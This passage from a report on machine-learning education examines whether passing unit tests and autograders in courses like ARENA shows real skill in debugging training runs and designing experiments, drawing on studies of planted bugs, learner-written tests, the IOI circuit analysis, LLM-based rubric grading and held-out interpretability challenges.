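| Measure the loss before training | About 10.8 | Missing mask |
| Train on the same two short texts over and over | Loss close to zero | Missing mask, which makes the task easier |
| Replace every input token with the same token | Higher loss than with real text | Missing scaling in attention |
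| Compute the gradient of one text's output with respect to another text | Zero | Any error that stays within one text |
| Compute the gradient of an output with respect to later tokens | Zero | Targets that the code forgot to shift by one token |
| Turn the batch back into words just before it enters the model | Readable text with shifted targets | Any error inside the model |

Only one of the six checks, the gradient with respect to later tokens, exposes a missing mask. An experienced person would probably choose it after seeing a loss lower than a correctly masked language model could reach, since that suggests the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. Someone who knows all six checks but can't connect them with symptoms may run the other five first.

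Training on one fixed batch is a good way to detect the DDPG bug. In the two-step example, the loss can't fall below 25, however long the critic trains. Other sensible checks would miss the bug. *DDPG Debugging Guide*, from a university course, lists broadcasting among the common mistakes and also recommends checking that the critic's values are in a plausible range, but a critic that has learned the average passes that check.

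AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* recommends probe environments, tiny tasks that help localise errors. The simplest one in AgileRL's *Probe Environments* has one situation, one action and a constant reward of 1, so the critic should learn a value of exactly 1. The faulty critic would pass this too, because the average of equal rewards is that same reward. A probe with two situations and different rewards would expose the bug. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* also advises watching the agent act, because it may be exploiting a flaw in the simulation that the learning curve doesn't reveal.

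Programmers can automate many of these checks. *neural net checklist*, a software project, provides ready-made assertions for the initial loss, for gradients that mix examples, and for training on one batch. Adding them to a course's notebooks would save learners time. But the course would then be choosing the checks, so passing them would again show little about whether learners could have chosen them on their own.

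### Novices with a faulty machine-learning program

Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, gave eight students at a Canadian university a machine-learning program that used census data to predict whether a person had a high income. The students had some experience implementing models but weren't experts. The program had three planted problems: its model was complex enough to memorise the training data, the code split the data without shuffling it, and high earners were so rare that training gave them too little weight. The students could use ChatGPT and didn't know how many problems there were.

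Two students solved all three problems, and four solved two. Bo and colleagues also measured how well each repaired program did on new data, using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the high earners without mislabelling many other people as high earners. The original program scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The students' programs scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the program worse. Bo and colleagues note that a partial solution could severely damage performance. Many students also had trouble deciding which numbers to look at, for instance whether performance on the training data or the test data mattered.

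The F1 scores correlated strongly with a five-question quiz on machine-learning concepts (r = 0.93) but not with the students' ratings of their own experience. Conceptual understanding may help a lot with this kind of debugging, but eight people are far too few to measure how much. Students who tested their own ideas with ChatGPT's help generally did better than those who asked it what was wrong and followed its suggestions, which fits Shen and Tamkin's results. Bo's students used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Current models would probably find more of the problems, which would improve the programs without showing that the students could debug them.

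There is little research on how people learn to debug. *A Think-Aloud Study of Novice Debugging* (2023) followed three students and identified comprehension, the use of evidence and an orderly way of working as important. Preliminary findings in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) suggest that a lack of formal education in testing and debugging can lead working engineers to improvise.

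### Reliance on automated feedback

If students depend heavily on test results to debug, they should do noticeably worse without them. *A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (Frankford, Antensteiner et al., 2025) compared three kinds of feedback with 212 students in introductory Java courses at two Austrian universities. Each student had 20 minutes for each of three exercises on arrays, with a different kind of feedback on each. Students saw only error messages and their program's output on one exercise, unit test results on another, and hints from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, on the third. They could submit as often as they liked, and a separate set of tests determined their final scores.

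| Feedback | Mean score | Median score | Median time between submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and program output | 41 | 24 | 64 seconds |
| Unit tests | 58 | 70 | 63 seconds |
| AI hints | 65 | 86 | 80 seconds |

The large gap between the first two rows suggests that many students who could repair a program with tests would have struggled without them. Some of the gap may come from differences between the exercises, though the instructors tried to make them equally hard. Of the 85 students who answered a later survey, 56% found unit tests the most helpful and 26% preferred the AI hints.

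This comparison doesn't show whether feedback keeps students from learning to debug, because Frankford and colleagues measured the scores while students had the feedback. They cite a large randomised study of students struggling with compilation errors. Adaptive feedback helped those students resolve errors more efficiently in lab sessions, but they did no better in exams.

In one study of programming assignments, students used immediate feedback from an autograder but still learned to test their code independently. The feedback also helped them learn and gain confidence, especially women and members of other underrepresented groups. This is the most direct evidence against the worry that tests make learners dependent. However, the penalty for lower scores at the University of British Columbia led some students to do more testing of their own, so some students may be able to test their code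 but not bother when an autograder does it for them.

*Coding Competency and Confidence to Prepare for Opportunity* (Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay, 2025) describes a mechanical engineering course that gradually withdraws its autograder. The share of hidden tests grows during the course, and by the end there is no autograder. The design is sensible, but the evaluation is too small to show whether it works, since only 6 of the 177 students answered one survey and 10 answered the other. Eight of the ten said that the autograder cut their debugging time, and two felt over-reliant on it. Four of the six said that hidden tests helped them learn to debug independently, yet the abstract reports that the tests did not help.

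Hidden tests also give students little practice in what professionals do after a test fails. Hogg (2024) points out in *A Case For Reflection In Autograding* that a professional can read the failed test and step through it with a debugger, a tool that pauses the program and displays its variables. A student who submits work to an autograder usually can't, because the test is hidden or the student lacks the experience. Hogg wrote tests that each examine a single action and describe exactly what went wrong. The 45 students who got these tests produced more correct solutions than the 47 who got ordinary ones. But the tests also left them less searching to do, so the result doesn't show that they became better at finding bugs. An advantage of public tests like ARENA's is that learners who make the effort can open them and step through them as a professional would.

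### Planted bugs

Courses can test debugging directly by giving learners a program that is already wrong. In Spinning Up's exercise, learners run DDPG three times with the bug and three times without it, at about ten minutes per run, and plot the results. They then find the bug and explain its effects without looking at the correct code for the two networks. In the course's first exercise, by contrast, learners write a function for a known formula and compare it with a reference.

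OpenAI still tells the learner from the start that there is a bug and shows what a healthy run looks like, so the learner doesn't have to notice the problem. A bonus question asks which settings would have hidden the bug. One answer is a batch size of 1, because the table then has only one entry, which is correct. To answer, a learner has to understand how the bug works, not just spot the missing `squeeze`.

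Generative AI has made such exercises easier to produce. *BugSpotter* (2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to write faulty programs and a set of tests to confirm the faults. Students supply an input for which the program gives the wrong output, much as in CS336's question about text decoding. They did about as well on these exercises as on instructor-written ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students also repaired deliberately faulty AI code, and about 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix.

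Instructors can score a planted-bug exercise by counting the faults a learner repairs, or by measuring how well the repaired program works. Bo and colleagues did both and accepted any sound solution to a correctly identified problem. For a course like ARENA, scoring each step of debugging separately would be more informative. Learners could get the code and loss curves of ten training runs, five with a bug, and say which are faulty. For each faulty run, they would name the responsible line, predict the result of a check that would confirm their explanation, and then repair the code. Without the bug-free runs, a learner could get full marks for noticing bugs by calling every run faulty. Some of the bug-free runs should perform badly for another reason, such as a poor learning rate (the size of the training steps), since a disappointing result in research is often not due to a bug.

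### Tests that learners write

Learners can also write the tests themselves, which makes them decide what could go wrong. In *How Students Unit Test*, Bai, Smith and Stolee (2021) had 54 undergraduate and graduate students do this in a two-hour session. For the main task, students got the rules of bowling and a Java scoring program with one faulty method. Bai and colleagues scored the tests by how many of the stated requirements they covered, how much of the code they ran, and how many mutants they caught.

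Most students were ineffective at finding the known defects. A common weakness was testing only the "happy path", meaning ordinary inputs that should work. About 70% of the students considered themselves at least competent at programming, but only 26% considered themselves competent at unit testing. Those with experience of unit tests ranked deciding what to check as the hardest part of writing one, and an exercise with a ready-made test makes that decision for the learner. Bai and colleagues caution that the task design and difficulties in understanding the code may have contributed to the poor results.

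People who write machine-learning notebooks often check their work informally. *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) found that they use assertions to catch errors in data and print values to monitor training or inspect a network's structure. A printed value helps only if the person reading it knows what it should be, while writing an assertion forces them to decide what to expect.

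A notebook could include this kind of exercise with little extra work. For the attention head, the course would leave out its own test and ask the learner to write one. It would then run the learner's test on the four mutants described earlier and on several correct versions of the code. The correct versions are necessary because a test that always fails catches every mutant. A learner whose test checked only the shape would get a low score. As with written questions, the score is evidence about the learner only if the learner works without AI.

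## Whether a pass shows skill in choosing experiments

A learner who can debug a training run may still not know which run to start. Choosing an experiment means deciding what question to ask and which result would answer it. An experiment helps a researcher decide between two explanations only if the explanations predict different results.

Suppose GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". It may have picked the name that occurs only once, or it may have picked whichever name came first. Testing a hundred more sentences with the same structure and new names wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the first name every time. Changing the ending to "Mary gave a bag to" would distinguish them, since the first explanation then predicts "John" and the second still predicts "Mary".

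The two experiments use the same code on different sentences. A unit test of that code passes either way, so it can't show whether the learner would have chosen the useful sentences.

### Choices behind the study of indirect object identification

ARENA's exercises on this task follow *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained GPT-2 small's behaviour with a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers had to make many choices to get this result, and a unit test could check only how the code carries them out.

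| Choice | Decision in the original study | What a unit test could check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to explain | Completing a sentence with the right name | Nothing |
| Model | GPT-2 small | That the notebook loads this model |
| Prompts | 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects | That every name is a single token |
| Metric | Mainly the logit difference | That the function subtracts the right logits |
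| Baseline | The same templates with three different names | That the code averages over these prompts |
| Parts of the model | Attention heads only | That the code leaves the other parts alone |
| Order of steps | Backwards from the output | The code for each step |
| Standard of success | Three measures of how well the circuit accounts for the behaviour | The calculation of each measure |

All of these tests could pass on a badly designed study, such as one whose metric doesn't suit its question. On the original prompts, GPT-2 prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although the right name has an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study the model's failures, and by its own measure GPT-2 gets 79.7% of the prompts right, which leaves about 200 failures in every 1,000 prompts. If only a preference for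 the wrong name counted as a failure, there would be about seven, which is very few to learn from.

The baseline is harder to choose. To find out what a head contributes, researchers replace its output with something uninformative and measure how far the logit difference falls. Replacing it with zero is simple, but later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with three different names. Sentences of the original kind all repeat a name, so an average over those would still contain the information that a name was repeated. A reference comparison could check the code for any of these baselines, but it couldn't show the learner which one to use.

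The result also depended on the standard of success. The 26 heads on their own reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit came even closer, but it left out the backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name. Disabling all the normal copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Someone who measured only the circuit's performance might have stopped at the smaller one. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike. The smaller circuit did clearly worse on this check when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets to remove, even the larger circuit failed.

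Finally, they used their explanation to predict a mistake. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should make it err more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. To check whether any extra sentence would have this effect, they also tried one that mentioned John instead, and the rate was 0.4%. A learner could write correct code for the first comparison without thinking to run this check.

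### What the learner receives

Other people have made nearly all of these choices before the task reaches an ARENA learner. McDougall started from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that already tries to replicate the original analysis. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, he describes writing functions for path patching, which changes the signal from one part of the model to another while leaving other routes unchanged. He found many variants, some quite complicated, so he made the simplest one the first exercise.

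A study guide for the same exercises, arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, supplies eight prompts, from four templates with two givers each. This set already rules out the explanation that the model outputs the first name. The guide also supplies the metric and a baseline, and it advises learners to keep the prompts, model, metric, baseline and type of intervention fixed when comparing results. This is good advice, but learners can follow it without knowing how to choose any of these.

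The guide's baseline differs from the one in the original study. Learners run the model on a sentence in which John is the giver and on its twin, in which Mary is. They then copy one internal value from the first run into the second and calculate

recovery = (patched − twin) / (original − twin)

where each term is a logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John". If the original sentence scores 3, the twin scores −3 and the patched run scores 0, the recovery is 0.5. Both sentences repeat a name, though. A head that signalled only that some name had occurred twice would produce the same output in both, and its recovery would be 0 even if the model couldn't do the task without it. A learner who has never had to choose a baseline could easily conclude that the head doesn't matter.

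Learners may also know the results in advance. arena-in-12-weeks' *The IOI circuit & activation patching* lists the three heads that should have a strong positive effect and the two that should have a strong negative one. The list helps learners notice faulty code, much as a reference comparison does for a single function, but it also means they don't have to decide what a surprising result means. In the newer guide, learners write a short report that includes one reason why the result might not hold more broadly. Giving that reason is much closer to experimental design, and a unit test couldn't mark it.

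Even questions that a course calls open-ended can leave students little to choose. In the transformer assignment at EPFL, students receive the model's settings and a target loss of about 1.3. One open-ended question is how to improve the model, and the course's answer lists eight ideas, including more layers, more data and longer training. A researcher with one week of computing time would have to pick one of these and decide how to tell whether it had worked.

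### Agreement with a published finding

A course could let learners plan their own experiments and could score their conclusions by comparing them with the published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this kind of scoring on AI systems. They had Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, work out what each component does in the circuits from six published analyses. One version of the system proposed hypotheses and designed its own experiments, averaging 14 tool calls per component. The other received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one step. A second language model then compared the explanations with the published ones.

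The two versions scored about the same, although the one that designed experiments had done more of what researchers do. For example, it tested whether a head that handles people's names also works for "the company" and "the client". This work didn't count towards the score, which was based only on the final explanation.

Claude could also list the heads in the indirect object circuit from memory. Its scores still depended partly on the experimental data, since they fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of it. They also found that a published answer can be doubtful. One study had labelled a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases across 150 ordinary texts. A learner who noticed this and disagreed with the published label would lose marks.

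These results come from AI agents, but the weakness is in the scoring method and would affect learners too. Someone studying with ARENA can read the original paper or ask a chatbot about it, and reach the expected conclusion without choosing any experiments.

### ARENA's evaluations week and capstone projects

In ARENA's week on language model evaluations, participants build tests of what a model can do or tends to do, which involves more design than rebuilding GPT-2. According to ARENA, participants in the eighth round got less immediate feedback than in earlier weeks and often felt that the exercises were less polished. Some wanted more explicit guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

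These are the parts that a unit test can't easily cover. Suppose a learner wants to know whether a model tells users what they want to hear, and finds that it agrees with the user's stated opinion on 60 of 100 questions. A test can confirm that the code counted the 60 answers correctly. But the figure means little until the learner also asks the questions without stating an opinion. If the model gives the same answers 54 times out of 100 in that case, the difference is six percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, its standard error is

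√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or seven points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the difference would be fairly convincing. The code would pass the same tests in all of these versions.

Participants' average rating of their own skill in designing evaluations still rose from 5.0 to 8.1 out of 10, but learners who don't know what makes an evaluation strong are unlikely to rate this skill accurately.

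The capstone, the research project in ARENA's final week, is much better evidence of skill in choosing experiments than a pass is, since the learner can pick the question, model, metric and baseline. ARENA also held a hackathon in the eighth round, and participants valued having two chances to run a self-contained project. Several suggested making the capstone or project work longer. The capstone week also includes career talks and advice, so research gets less than a full week.

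Someone still has to judge the projects. The results alone are a poor guide, because a well-designed experiment may find nothing, and a striking plot may come from a bad design. An assessor would need to know which alternatives the learner considered, which result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the idea came from the learner, a partner or a teaching assistant. ARENA's surveys can't show how good the projects were.

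### Grading choices that depend on each other

Comparing answers with a reference works badly for open tasks because the right answer to a later question can depend on a student's earlier choice. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) gives an example with three linked questions. Students first remove one input from a model and justify the choice. They then retrain the model and report how the error changed. Finally, they compare the two models.

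Suppose the model predicts house prices. One student removes the number of bedrooms, and the error barely changes because floor area contains much of the same information. Another removes the floor area, and the error doubles. The conclusion that the input hardly mattered would be correct only in the first notebook. An instructor could store a reference result for every choice, but five inputs, three types of model and four metrics would already make 60 combinations.

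Hajizada and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar built a system that grades such notebooks with a language model. The system turns the instructor's solution into a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. It then loosens any criterion that is too specific to that solution, so that "removes the number of bedrooms" might become "removes an input and gives a sound reason". Staff check the rubric before grading begins. The language model reads all the linked questions together, including the student's plots, and grades later answers in light of earlier ones. It can detect when a student argues for removing the number of bedrooms but then removes the floor area. It can also deduct points only once for a mistake that the student carries through all three answers.

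They used the system for four assessments in a machine-learning course with 24 students, and instructors reviewed every score. To compare the system with human graders, two instructors independently marked five students' homework, for a total of 130 question scores. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 between the two instructors, 0.87 between the system and one instructor, and 0.84 between the system and the other.

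The system also regraded 171 archived submissions from nine lab assessments. When it used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, its total scores correlated with staff scores at 0.73 to 0.98, and the average difference ranged from about 4% to 20% of the available marks. The assessment with the 20% difference still had a correlation of 0.93, so the system ranked students much as the staff did but gave them quite different marks.

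Scores also varied when the system graded the same work again. Over five runs on one homework assignment, GPT-4.1 gave 65% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. With GPT-5, only 13% got the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. Hajizada and colleagues attribute this mostly to temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. They could set it to zero for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5.

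Open-ended questions remained the main source of uncertainty. The rubric deducts points for faults, and nobody can list every fault an open comparison might have. Hajizada and colleagues report that agreement with human scores was often strong even on these questions, but they leave a breakdown by question type for future work. The evidence also comes from one small course, and the human graders in the homework comparison had built the system.

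Even a perfect version of this system would grade only some of the choices in an experiment. In the example, the instructor has already chosen the experiment, which is to remove an input. The loosened rubric accepts any well-justified input, so a student who picks an uninformative one could score as highly as a student who picks the most informative. But the rubric does assess whether students can draw a conclusion that fits their own results, which a unit test with one stored answer can't do.

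### Challenges scored on held-out data

Another approach is to set a question with a definite answer and let learners find it however they like. Alejandro Acelas designed three interpretability challenges of this kind, modelled on the capture-the-flag contests in which people practise computer security by finding a hidden piece of text. Participants study a small transformer and submit a solution, which a website scores on examples the participants haven't seen.

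In the easiest challenge, the model detects palindromes, but Acelas has set all the weights of one attention head to zero. Participants have to work out what the head should do and set its weights by hand. In the next challenge, the model adds short binary numbers. Participants may run it on sequences of up to 9 tokens and must predict what it does with sequences of 24 tokens, where it performs a related but different task.

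In the third challenge, the model normally copies every other token of its input. Acelas trained it to behave differently on five hidden patterns, each covering about 10,000 sequences. A pattern might be that every token is a multiple of 3. The score depends on several hundred random sequences from each pattern. Someone who found and memorised 20 examples of a pattern would recognise only about 0.2% of its test sequences, so a high score requires finding the rule or something very close to it.

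A good score is stronger evidence of research skill than a pass in a guided exercise, because nobody tells the participant which head to examine or which inputs to compare. They have to choose a series of experiments that leads to an explanation. A wrong explanation, even a plausible one, usually fails on the held-out data.

The score doesn't show how the participant found the answer, though. Acelas bans training the missing head with gradient descent, because that would find the weights without any understanding. He also bans searching for the hidden patterns by running huge batches of inputs. A solution that breaks these rules can score as well as one that follows them, and so can one from an AI system. A low score is also hard to interpret, because Acelas had made only preliminary attempts at the two harder challenges himself and warned that they might be impossible with the tools then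 available.

One of Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles* shows another limit of held-out scoring. A small model counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and the solver has to find out how. Correctly predicting the model's answers on held-out sequences wouldn't show that the solver had succeeded, because anyone can count the symbols without looking at the model. A better test would ask solvers to predict something that depends on the mechanism, such as which sequences the model will get wrong with a particular attention head disabled.

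In all these challenges, the organiser picks the model and the question, and guarantees that there is something to find. Researchers have no such guarantee, and much of their skill is in choosing questions worth the time.

A course could test one part of this skill automatically by asking learners for an experiment instead of an answer. For the sentence about Mary and John, the course could write each explanation as a short function and ask learners for prompts that would tell the two apart:

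```python
def occurs_once(names):
    return min(names, key=names.count)

def comes_first(names):
    return names[0]

useful = [p for p in prompts if occurs_once(p) != comes_first(p)]
```

Each prompt is a list of the names in the order they appear. For Mary, John, John, both functions return "Mary", so the prompt is useless. For Mary, John, Mary, they return "John" and "Mary" respectively, so this prompt would distinguish between the explanations. The learner's score could be the share of useful prompts. This would work for any pair of explanations that an instructor can turn into code, but the learner still wouldn't have to think of the explanations.
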